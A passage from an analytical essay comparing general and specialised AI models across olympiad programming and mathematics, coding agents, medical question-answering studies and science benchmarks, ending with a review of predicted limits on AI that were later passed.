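A later experiment kept the model fixed. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) used gpt-oss-120b, a general model whose weights anyone can download. The model wrote 5,000 programs for each subtask of the 2025 informatics olympiad, and the researchers compared ways of choosing 50 per problem. Random choice scored 300.10, while choosing the programs with the longest reasoning, which is close to OpenAI's rule for o3, scored 277.36.

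Their own procedure, GenCluster, scored 446.75, enough for gold. Like o1-ioi's procedure, it groups programs by their outputs. The model then compares representatives of the clusters two at a time, and GenCluster first submits programs from the clusters that win most often.

A hand-designed procedure thus added almost 150 points to a general model. OpenAI's conclusion that o3's training "eliminated the need" for such a procedure may be true of o3, but it didn't hold for all general models.

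GenCluster is also hard to classify as the kind of expert knowledge Sutton warns about. People designed it, but it contains no advice about particular algorithms. It is a form of search, and its score rose steadily with more compute, from 332.27 with 50 programs per subtask to 446.75 with 5,000.

### A specialised system at the 2026 informatics olympiad

In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) ran a specialised system during the 2026 olympiad. To build it, they fine-tuned Nemotron-3-Ultra, a large general model from NVIDIA, on contest solutions and reasoning written by another general model, GLM-5.2.

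During the contest, the system worked on each problem in five rounds. In each of the first four, it wrote 200 programs, submitted ten that differed as much as possible, and used their scores to guide the next round. In the fifth, it wrote 1,000 programs, ran them all on generated test inputs, and used the results to choose its last ten submissions. It scored 535.4 out of 600. Gold required 361.12, and the best human contestant scored 498.27. The researchers kept to the human limits on time, internet access and submissions, but the run was unofficial and the organisers did not supervise it.

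The benefit of specialisation depends on the part of the system. Fine-tuning raised the large model's score for a single attempt at the 2025 problems from 45.5% to 59.4%, but its general-purpose teacher, GLM-5.2, scored 66.0%. Running GLM-5.2 through the same five rounds would show whether the fine-tuning was worthwhile for anyone who could use that model instead.

The rounds of feedback mattered more. On the 2025 problems, an earlier version of the fine-tuned model scored 343.9 points after the first round and 502.0 after the fifth.

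The last changes for the 2026 contest, such as the larger final round, added little or nothing. After the contest, Ficek and colleagues ran their standard procedure five times on the same problems. It averaged 521.72, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The live result was less than 14 points above that average and well within the range. Both versions used a model fine-tuned for contests, so this comparison does not measure the value of the fine-tuning.

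The live run used up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. To produce enough programs in time, the researchers also stored the model's numbers at lower precision, which made it 3.7 times as fast but lowered its single-attempt score by 6.6 percentage points. They present the result as a comparison of systems under the same contest rules and acknowledge that the human contestants had far fewer resources.

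Specialisation helped a small model much more. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised Nemotron-3-Nano from 21.7% to 48.5% on a single attempt at the 2025 problems, slightly above the large model before its fine-tuning. The small model uses about 3 billion weights at a time, compared with 55 billion for the large one. With five rounds of feedback, the small model scored 468 points, enough for gold. That is a good reason to specialise on a tight budget, even if a larger general model is better.

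Some of o1-ioi's procedure had become unnecessary by 2026. Ficek and colleagues no longer split problems by hand, because their model could choose which subtasks to attempt, and they needed far fewer programs. But in their final round they used test inputs written by the model and checkers to validate them, as OpenAI had two years earlier.

### The mathematical olympiad from 2024 to 2026

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), contestants must write complete proofs for six problems worth seven points each. The best AI result in 2024 came from two purpose-built systems, described in Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

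AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets software check every step. It combined a pre-trained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm and practised on millions of problems. It trained on each proof that passed the check, and continued training during the contest on variations of the contest problems. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a symbolic engine, which derives new facts about a figure by applying rules. It solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language.

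AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one short of gold, and solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. People had to translate the problems into formal language by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours. As with AlphaZero in chess, a general method had produced a specialised system.

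A year later, general models working in ordinary language did better. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a version of Google's Gemini solved five problems for 35 points, a gold-medal score. It worked from the official problem statements within the students' time limit, and the olympiad's coordinators graded its proofs. OpenAI also announced that its model had solved five problems, with former medallists grading the answers. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in a blog post, said the result came through general-purpose reinforcement learning and more compute while answering, "not via narrow, task-specific methodology".

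Google still prepared its entry specifically for olympiad problems, although it had dropped the formal language and separate geometry program it used in 2024. Luong and Lockhart write that the company gave this version of Gemini extra training on theorem proving, access to a selected collection of good solutions, and hints on how to approach olympiad problems.

The models available to the public were considerably weaker. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on newly released contest problems, found that they scored below 40% on the same olympiad. Huang and Yang, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, then brought public models from three companies to gold level, using carefully designed prompts to make each model check and revise its own proofs. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that earlier public models already had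 much of what they needed for such problems, and that Google's result realised this potential. Huang and Yang's result fits that view, since prompts don't change a model's weights.

The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported that in 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced a perfect score at the maths olympiad, a result that only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, attributed Xiaohongshu's 42 points to its model dots-note-3.0. But van Weelie (2026), in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*, reports that the company used a branch of the model inside a scaffold built for the olympiad, which generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. The score, which the company describes as officially certified,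 is therefore a result for the whole system rather than for the model the company later released.

Better evidence for general models comes from a test aimed at cutting costs. Cline, which makes an AI programming tool, ran eight models in it on the 2026 IMO problems. According to Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, the graders didn't know which model had written which proof. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, scored 30 points, one above the gold threshold, for 12 cents. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost about 140 times as much. One run so close to the threshold doesn't show that DeepSeek's model would reliably win gold. Still, two years earlier Google DeepMind had narrowly missed gold with two specialised systems, manual translation of the problems and days of computation.

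### Instructions and scaffolds in everyday programming

Programmers often give AI agents detailed instructions or put them inside a scaffold, but better models may not need this help. Some scaffolds supply an ability that the model lacks. When OpenAI tested an early version of o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, it used a scaffold called Agentless because it hadn't trained that model to run code or edit files with tools. Training can later supply the same ability, making the scaffold unnecessary.

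In *agentic testing* (September 2026), the programmer Dan Luu examined how expert advice in instructions affects a coding agent's results. Luu compared 26 versions of a prompt asking the agent to implement the compression format Zstd. One version gave no advice about testing, and most of the others named a testing technique or tool. Luu also tried four "skills", which are files of instructions that an agent can open as it works. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at two levels of effort, with 80 runs for each combination. Luu measured how often the finished program passed every hidden test.

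Giving the agents no advice worked well above average. They usually applied a suggested technique superficially and relied on the ordinary tests they would have written anyway. When Luu told them to use Verus, a tool for proving that code meets its specification, they proved facts that had little to do with likely bugs, and some proofs just restated their assumptions. Test-driven development, which means writing tests before the code, doubled the number of tests but lowered the success rate. One official skill raised costs by 26% at medium effort and 41% at very high effort without making the programs more correct.

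Another skill came from a collection with 250,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Agents given this skill did almost as well as agents given no advice, but mainly because of runs in which they used it little or not at all. The agent succeeded in all seven runs in which it never opened the skill's file and in all nine in which it opened the file late.

A short skill that Luu had written in about two minutes scored highest. Its instructions were to think about where subtle bugs were likely and to choose tests on which a correct program and one with a plausible mistake would give different results. Luu wrote it to steer the agents away from known bad habits, whereas the other skills read more like tutorials. The agents still followed it only partly. In one run, the agent correctly identified bit order as a risk but missed the error because it tested with a palindrome, which is the same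 in both directions.

Luu warns against drawing strong conclusions from the ranking. With so many versions, some would beat the plain prompt by luck, and "Make no mistakes", which Luu had included as a joke, scored slightly above it. The experiment also involved only one main task and one model. But it shows that a technique can be valuable to experts even when naming it in a prompt is nearly useless. Luu gets better results by looking at what an agent has done and adding a few sentences in response, which also uses expert knowledge but applies it to a particular mistake.

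Prompting advice can go out of date quickly. Luu found that several ways of prompting GPT-5.5 stopped working or became less reliable with GPT-5.6, although the newer model was more capable overall. A company that sells carefully written prompts would have to retest them with every new model.

Automatic checks on finished code may stay useful longer, because they don't depend on the model following advice. Luu reports in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that heavy testing without human review produced much better software than any process that relied on review. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), lists the checks the company applies to AI-written code: style rules, many tests, daily runs on random inputs, and automated reviews for quality and security. Claude, the company's own model, runs some of them. Cherny warns that code written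 without such checks can become messy and hard to maintain.

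## Do general models beat specialist tools in medicine and science?

A general model overtook the best specialised one on medical exam questions in 2023, and a newer general model widened the lead a year later. It is less clear whether general models beat the specialist tools that doctors use at work, because two studies from June 2026 had opposite results. In the sciences, how well a general model compares depends largely on whether it was trained on the right kind of data.

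### Med-PaLM 2 and Medprompt

When language models were small, training them on medical text gave a clear advantage. Google took a similar approach with a much larger general model, PaLM 2, which it fine-tuned on medical questions to produce Med-PaLM 2 (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*). Clinicians wrote worked examples for the prompts, and Google ran the model as many as 44 times to answer a single question.

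Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA, a benchmark of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. OpenAI's GPT-4, a general model, scored 81.4% when its prompt included five worked examples.

Nori and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, then raised GPT-4's score without changing its weights. Their method, Medprompt, has five steps:

1. GPT-4 answers a large set of practice questions and writes out its reasoning. Software keeps only the questions where GPT-4's answer matches the known one.
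2. A second model converts each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. When a new question arrives, software finds the five most similar practice questions and puts them into the prompt, together with GPT-4's reasoning and answers.
4. GPT-4 answers the new question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, because models tend to favour certain positions.
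5. The most frequent answer wins.

With Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 90.2%, an error rate 27% lower than Med-PaLM 2's. The researchers had set aside a fifth of the questions in each of their nine medical benchmarks until the end, and GPT-4 did slightly better on those than on the rest. The gain therefore probably didn't come from tuning the method to questions they had already seen. GPT-4's training data could still have included some of the questions.

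Nori and colleagues tested expert knowledge directly by giving GPT-4 either the clinicians' worked examples from Med-PaLM 2 or reasoning it had written itself. Without voting, it scored 83.8% with the clinicians' reasoning and 86.9% with its own. GPT-4's explanations were longer and more detailed, and may have suited the model better.

Medprompt, Microsoft's method for prompting GPT-4, contains no medical rules, and it helped about as much on exams in subjects such as law, accounting and electrical engineering. But it does need practice questions with correct answers, which people with medical knowledge wrote. Google used such questions to fine-tune PaLM 2, while Microsoft put relevant ones in GPT-4's prompt. GPT-4 took the lead without medical fine-tuning, but this doesn't show that fine-tuning is useless, because the two models were different to begin with and nobody tested a fine-tuned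 GPT-4.

### Did o1-preview still need Medprompt?

A year later, most of the procedure had become unnecessary. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

| System | MedQA score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with five worked examples | 81.4% |
| Med-PaLM 2 | 86.5% |
| GPT-4 with Medprompt | 90.2% |
| Med-Gemini, fine-tuned on medical data and able to search the web | 91.1% |
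| o1-preview with a plain prompt | 96.0% |

o1-preview also scored 98.2% on 275 questions from Japan's medical licensing exam of February 2024, compared with 92.7% for GPT-4 with Medprompt. The exam took place after o1-preview's training data ended, so memorised answers can't easily explain the result.

Worked examples had helped GPT-4 but lowered o1-preview's score on MedQA. Training had replaced some of the human design, as with o1-ioi's procedure for programming contests. Running the model several times and taking a vote, the part of Medprompt that most plainly turns extra computation into better answers, still improved o1-preview's results on every benchmark.

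However, GPT-4 with Medprompt beat o1-preview on a test of clinical knowledge, 95.8% to 93.6%. MedQA was close to saturation, and some of its questions have wrong or ambiguous answers. Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of what a doctor needs from a tool, such as a source to check.

### The *Nature Medicine* study

Many doctors now put their questions to specialised products such as OpenEvidence, which answers more than a million questions a day from US physicians, and UpToDate Expert AI. Both are built on language models. Their makers add medical training, retrieval of medical documents or both, but haven't published the details.

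*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, December 2025) reported that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all beat both clinical tools on 1,000 questions from MedQA and HealthBench. HealthBench is a set of health conversations that OpenAI created, with detailed rules for grading the replies.

The journal's referees raised serious objections in the published *Peer Review File*. An OpenAI model had graded the answers to OpenAI's benchmark, and another OpenAI model had ranked first. Both benchmarks were public, so the general models might have seen the questions in training. No physician had judged any of the answers.

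The final version, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, used newer general models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. For HealthBench, the researchers replaced the single grader with a vote among those same three models, so the models still graded their own answers. They also added 100 questions that clinicians at the NYU Langone hospital system had asked its private version of GPT during routine care. Twelve physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. Three physicians scored each answer without knowing which system had written it.

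| System | Average score from physicians (1 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

These scores are the study's best evidence, because the questions had never been public and no AI model graded the answers. All twelve physicians ranked the three general models above the two clinical products. They found no significant difference between the systems in harmful advice or invented facts. UpToDate Expert AI refused to answer 19% of the questions, while the general models and OpenEvidence refused 1% to 3%.

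OpenEvidence's main weakness was clarity, on which it averaged 2.84. The researchers described its correctness as comparable and concluded that its problem was communication rather than knowledge. Google AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results, also scored in the lower group. It isn't a medical product, so medical specialisation can't be the whole reason for the low scores.

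### The study by Feng and colleagues

The same month, Feng, Patel and colleagues found the reverse in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026). They took questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June, reworded them slightly to protect privacy, and compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all of which could search the web. In each comparison, a physician in the relevant specialty saw two answers side by side in identical formatting, without the systems' names, and judged which was better on five measures. In total, 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons on 620 questions.

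The main result is a win difference, which is the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. A score of +100 means that physicians always preferred the system, and zero means that wins and losses balance. On accuracy, the scores were:

| System | Win difference on accuracy |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 |

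OpenEvidence also led on clinical usefulness, completeness, ease of checking and quality of sources. Its largest lead, +38.8, was on sources. These results come from physicians who saw only the text of the answers. Its lead on all five measures was larger among physicians who also saw the citations.

Many of the accuracy judgements were ties or mild preferences. When physicians compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, they thought OpenEvidence was more accurate in 45.0% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and they saw no difference in about 40%. If only "much better" counts as a win, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy shrinks to 9.6 percentage points.

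The company OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, sent out the survey and paid the physicians who took part. None of the researchers works for it, and Feng analysed the results without knowing which system was which. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the survey. About half of the respondents had OpenEvidence accounts. Those without one also rated its answers as more accurate (+22.6, compared with +33.8 among account holders), so loyalty to a familiar product explains at most part of the lead.

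### Why did the two studies disagree?

| | *Nature Medicine* study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the real questions | A hospital's private version of GPT | OpenEvidence |
| Access to OpenEvidence | By hand in a browser | Through its programming interface |
| Graders | 12 physicians | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
| Scoring | One answer at a time | Two answers side by side |
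| Measures | Correctness, completeness, safety, clarity | Accuracy, clinical usefulness, source quality, ease of checking, completeness |
| Vendor's role | None in running the study | Ran the survey and paid the graders |

Each study drew its real questions from a product on the winning side. Doctors probably learn what a tool does well and ask it those kinds of questions, which would favour that tool in a test. But Feng and colleagues also used 187 questions from HealthBench, and physicians still preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy (+14.1). In the *Nature Medicine* study, the general models had beaten OpenEvidence on questions from the same benchmark. The source of the questions may have affected the size of OpenEvidence's lead, but it can't explain all of the disagreement between the studies.

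Newer general models don't explain the difference in results either, since they should have been harder for OpenEvidence to beat. Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested in both studies. It came first with the NYU physicians but lost to OpenEvidence in the later study. OpenEvidence may have improved in between. The NYU researchers collected its answers in September 2025 and February 2026, while Feng and colleagues used the version available on 15 June 2026.

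How researchers access OpenEvidence could also affect the results. One referee pointed out that a browser version may have hidden instructions or cut answers short. The NYU researchers replied that they had no real choice, because the clinical products offered no public API. Feng and colleagues did have API access, and used it partly to avoid errors from copying answers from a web page.

Answer length strongly affected the results in the study by Feng and colleagues. On accuracy, the three general models had win differences between −20.9 and −25.5 when their answers were shorter, and between +2.1 and +7.1 when they were longer. This hurt GPT-5.5's results most, because its answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of comparisons. Physicians may have mistaken brevity for inaccuracy, or the longer answers may have contained more correct information. OpenEvidence kept a lead of +17.2 even when its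 answers were shorter, so length doesn't explain its success.

The choice of measures probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' results. The NYU physicians scored clarity, where OpenEvidence was weakest. The physicians in the later study scored sources and ease of checking, where it was strong, and didn't score clarity separately. The studies still disagree about accuracy, but less than the headlines suggest, because the NYU researchers found OpenEvidence's correctness comparable.

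Neither study checked the answers to its real questions against established correct answers. In the study by Feng and colleagues, half of the judgements took about two minutes or less, though each covered two answers and five measures. In both studies, physicians often disagreed about individual answers. Averages over hundreds of judgements can still be reliable, but they measure physicians' opinions of the answers, so a fluent but wrong answer could score well.

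Replacing the physicians with AI graders wouldn't solve this. Feng and colleagues had the three general models repeat the comparisons. The models mostly agreed with the physicians about the best system but ranked the others very differently, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. These results are a reason to give little weight to the HealthBench scores in the *Nature Medicine* study.

Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction of the NYU study and accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest. The company says the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that their paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, who led the study, said the team stood by its results and had disclosed the relevant interests. OpenEvidence's role in the rival study is at least as relevant as the NYU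 team's interests, though Feng and colleagues disclosed that role and released their questions, answers and ratings for others to check.

In the *Nature Medicine* study, a medical product did worse than general models on questions from real clinicians, but Feng and colleagues found that such a product can beat general models when doctors compare answers to the sort of questions they ask it. Neither study isolated what specialisation contributed, because nobody ran the language model inside OpenEvidence without the company's additions. Feng and colleagues also gave the general models only limited instructions, so better prompts might have narrowed the gap.

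One referee cited a third test, NOHARM, which measures the safety of medical advice. A specialised model beat the best general one on it by a very small margin. None of these studies measured whether patients did better. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to say that any of these systems improves patient outcomes.

Some doctors use both kinds of tool. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up facts such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. This division makes sense because looking up a dose depends on having the right document, while a difficult case requires reasoning over many details. The averages in both studies mix the two kinds of question.

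### Reading experiments and biological sequences

Science offers an unusual chance to see the same specialised model lose one kind of test and win another.

General models did better than specialist science models on questions about experimental evidence. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 general models and four science models on 1,116 questions from chemistry, biology and materials science. Answering them involves interpreting material such as spectra, microscope images or photographs of gels, and drawing only the conclusions that the evidence supports. The general models averaged 37.3%, and the science models averaged 25.0%. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, and the best science model scored 29.0%.

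All four science models come from one family, Intern, so the result may reflect that family more than scientific training in general. Han and colleagues also warn that the groups differ in size and training. Still, the errors suggest why extra scientific knowledge might not help much here. In the typical model, about a third of the errors came from reading figures imprecisely, for instance when a question required an exact value from a graph. About a fifth came from relying on familiar knowledge when the figure showed something else. More scientific text in training wouldn't help a model read graphs more precisely, and it might make the model more likely to answer from memory.

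One of those four models did far better on biological sequences. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), the Shanghai AI Laboratory's report on its own model, describes a system with a trillion weights and extra training on scientific text and images. The model was tested on a benchmark about the properties of DNA, RNA and proteins, where a typical task is to predict from a protein's sequence how well the protein withstands heat. It scored 52.5, compared with 12.0 for Gemini 3 Pro and 10.2 for GPT-5.2.

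Ordinary text seldom pairs long biological sequences with measurements of this kind, so a general model has had little chance to learn the connection. Intern-S1-Pro's training included data from the same source as the benchmark, which covered the tasks as well as the biology. The result shows the value of the right data, but it leaves open whether Gemini or GPT could learn the same tasks. Newer general models may already do better.

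The laboratory also compared Intern-S1-Pro with a narrower biology model trained on the same underlying data. Intern-S1-Pro won on 17 of 21 tasks and averaged 52.5, compared with 39.2 for the narrower model. The narrower model still scored more than three times as high as Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2. On these tasks, training on biological data made the largest difference, and using a larger, broader model helped further. However, the laboratory had also rewritten the data in more fluent language for its own model, which may explain part of the gap between the two.

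The advantage didn't extend to every scientific task. Intern-S1-Pro led on predicting the properties of materials, but Gemini 3 Pro beat it on biological microscopy, 69.0 to 63.3. That loss fits Intern-S1-Pro's poor results on experimental figures.

A specialised input can also help. Intern-S1-Pro has a separate module for signals such as brain recordings and animal calls, which divides a signal into segments and adapts their length to the sampling rate. In one comparison, Intern-S1-Pro beat several general models on all nine signal tasks, leading the best of them by 1.5 to 70 points. The other models were small or older, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had to take the signals as text or images. Like convolution in image networks, the module builds in an assumption about the form of the data, but no facts about brains or animals.

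### Conflict reports and medical jargon

Two studies of small models come closer to isolating the effect of specialised training, because the systems they compare are more alike.

Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, compared how well two language models sorted reports of terrorist incidents into categories such as bombing, kidnapping and hijacking. The specialist model, ConfliBERT, was trained on texts about armed conflict. The other, ModernBERT, is a newer general model trained on two trillion tokens. Meher fine-tuned ModernBERT on about 170,000 incidents from before 2017 and tested both models on later ones. ConfliBERT classified 79.3% correctly and ModernBERT 75.5%.

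The two systems did almost equally well on bombings and kidnappings. Meher attributes most of the gap to rare categories, such as hijackings. But those categories make up less than 2% of the incidents, so missing all of them would lower the score by less than two points, while the gap is almost four. Some of the remaining errors must involve more common incidents, perhaps including ordinary attacks that the general model misclassified as rare ones. Both systems are small classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels. Meher didn't compare them with a large model such as GPT or Claude.

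*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B, a small general model, with a version that other developers had fine-tuned on medical text. The general model scored higher on both tasks. When asked to choose the right definition of a medical term, it scored 76.1% and the medical model scored 74.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. When asked whether a word in a patient's record was jargon, the general model scored 58.8% and the medical model 53.1%, where guessing would give 50%.

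The medical model labelled ordinary terms as jargon too often. This accounted for all but one of the 368 cases that it got wrong and the general model got right. It was also more confident in its mistakes. Keng and Sun traced the problem to a few parts of the network that pushed the model towards the answer "jargon". When they reduced the influence of those parts, the medical model caught up with the general one. Fine-tuning had apparently left the model's knowledge of the terms largely intact but biased its answers. The result shows that training on more medical text doesn't automatically improve a model's grasp of medical words, but it comes from one small model and one way of tuning it, so it doesn't mean that medical fine-tuning is usually harmful.

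### When did specialisation pay?

Specialisation helped most clearly when it supplied information that was rare in general models' training data. Biological sequences are the best example. This advantage comes from the data, so it could disappear if the developer of a general model obtained the same data. It should last longer where the data are private, expensive to collect or constantly changing.

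Specialization probably also helped when a product suited the way its users work. Doctors need to check an answer before acting on it, and OpenEvidence's lead was largest on sources. A general model with web search can find many of the same papers, but it also has to choose the authoritative ones and present them so that a doctor can use them quickly. It is still unknown whether OpenEvidence's advantage comes from its documents, its training or its presentation.

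For small models doing one narrow job repeatedly, the choice between a general and a specialist model depends on how much errors matter. Meher recommends considering how common the important categories are, how many errors the research can tolerate, and what computing power and expertise are available. Someone counting bombings could fine-tune a general model cheaply and lose almost no accuracy. Someone studying rarer events such as hijackings has more reason to use ConfliBERT, a specialist model. Meher advises having people check the rare cases with either model.

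Extra training helped least where the general model already had the knowledge, as with medical jargon, or where a much better general model arrived soon afterwards, as happened to Med-PaLM 2. One of the *Nature Medicine* referees suggested that general models may benefit from faster updates, and that specialised ones could regain the advantage if general progress slows. A company that keeps its documents and checks separate from the underlying model can reduce the risk of being overtaken by switching to a newer model. A company that has put most of its expertise into one model's weights must repeat the training for each new model and test whether the result still beats the general model it started from.

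## Which claimed limits were passed, and how soon?

AI systems passed most of the best-known claimed limits within about two and a half years of their being proposed. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, took the longest, at five years. In several cases the successful system was more than a plain language model, and critics dispute whether those results count.

These cases are famous partly because the claims failed, so we can't use them to estimate what share of such claims fail. Portside's *Where AI Predictions Go Wrong*, a repost of a 2024 Vox article, has the same problem. Its writer bookmarks confident statements that language models can't do some reasoning task, and "reasonably often" finds that GPT-4 or a rival already can. The article gives no count of the bookmarked claims that held up.

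| Claim | Date | What passed it | Months | Was it the kind of system the claim was about? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus: GPT-2's simple errors show that predicting words doesn't produce understanding | January 2020 | Later versions of GPT-3, on most of the published examples | 29 or fewer | Yes |
| Yann LeCun: even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object moves with the table under it | January 2022 | GPT-4 | 14 | Nearly; GPT-4 could also take images |
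| Bryan Caplan: no AI will get As on five of six of his exams by January 2029 | January 2023 | GPT-4, on one exam | 2 | Yes, but one exam didn't settle the bet |
| François Chollet: larger language models alone won't solve ARC-AGI | June 2024, about puzzles from 2019 | OpenAI's o3 | 6 (61 from the first puzzles) | Disputed |
| Humanity's Last Exam: best score of 8% | January 2025 | Claude Fable 5.2, with 74.2% | 22 | Yes, but with tools |
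| Nate Silver: at least 10 to 15 years until AI matches the best human forecasters | 2024, repeated July 2025 | Several systems, probably, on one benchmark | 12 from the repetition | Language models inside a scaffold |
| Survey of AI researchers: AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize ones in about 2054 | December 2024 | OpenAI's agents | 21 | Yes; the question was about AI in general |

### Marcus's frogs and LeCun's table

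In January 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an essay about sentences that OpenAI's GPT-2 had completed badly. When Marcus typed that six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, GPT-2 gave the new total as seventeen. He treated such mistakes as evidence that predicting the next word doesn't produce an understanding of the world, and recommended other approaches. He didn't say that no language model would ever answer the frog problem correctly.

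GPT-3 came out a few months later. In August 2020, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a new list, this time of GPT-3's failures. In one example, someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continues the story with the drinker's death. The blogger Scott Alexander went back to both lists in June 2022 and found that newer models got most of the examples right.

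Marcus and Davis replied that the examples were only illustrations and that new failures of the same kind were easy to find. They were right about method, because once an example is on the web, the next model may train on it, and a company can also correct it by hand. But the reply defends a claim only as long as models keep failing on new examples. Models that solve new olympiad problems within weeks of their publication can't be relying on memorised answers to earlier examples.

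Marcus's later lists are harder to pass by patching. In 2022 he challenged Elon Musk to a bet on five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029. They included following the plot of a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and turning any proof from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. The kitchen task tests robots as much as language models. The prediction about proofs now looks much less safe, because OpenAI's system took only 17 hours to produce a checked version of its own proof about fluid flow, described below, though that was one proof and Marcus wrote about arbitrary ones.

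Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a more specific example on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun said there was "no text in the world, I believe, that explains this", so a model trained on text would never learn it, however powerful it became. GPT-4 handled such questions easily when it came out in March 2023, as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out in 2024.

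LeCun said "never", so GPT-4's success refutes his claim about the table. He wrongly assumed that a model can learn only what somebody has stated explicitly. People have written a lot about spilled drinks, moving furniture and things sliding off trays, and a model can combine what it learns from these descriptions. LeCun's defenders can reply that GPT-4 also accepted images, so its success doesn't strictly prove that text was enough, and that answering a question about a table is different from controlling a robot that has to move one. LeCun had argued for years that machines need to learn from video and other sensory data, so he wouldn't be changing his position by falling back on that argument, but he can no longer use the table as evidence for it.

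Researchers working on language models made similar mistakes. Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of machine learning, recalls in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025) that in about 2021 he was fairly sure that training a model to predict the next word couldn't produce coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs, or any internal model of the world. He now asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to name a specific one in advance, and to admit the error if a model crosses it.

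### Caplan's economics exam

In January 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a midterm exam from his course at George Mason University and graded its answers a D. He then bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would get As on five out of six of his exams by the end of January 2029.

Two months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm. Caplan had written the exam in autumn 2022, and GPT-4's pre-training data mostly ended in September 2021, so memorised answers can't easily explain the grade. Generous marking is also unlikely, because Caplan marked the exam himself and had bet against the AI. GPT-4 was a general model with no special tools for economics, so it wasn't a hybrid.

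One A didn't win Barnett the bet, because the terms required five. It makes sense for a bet to cover several exams, because a model may get lucky on one. Still, Caplan had allowed six years for the whole task, and the improvement from a D to an A took two months.

### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, introduced the ARC puzzles in November 2019 in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule, such as filling in enclosed shapes or continuing a pattern, turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, which most people find fairly easy. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the organisers keep some puzzles secret, so memorising published answers doesn't help much.

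Language models did very badly for years. GPT-4o scored about 5% in June 2024, when Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop announced a contest with more than a million dollars in prizes. Chollet argued that larger language models would memorise more patterns without getting better at adapting to new ones. Six months later, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a non-public set of puzzles, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute. The contest's target was 85%, but o3 wasn't eligible for the prize, which required open code and strictly limited computation. OpenAI had also trained o3 on most of the public training puzzles.

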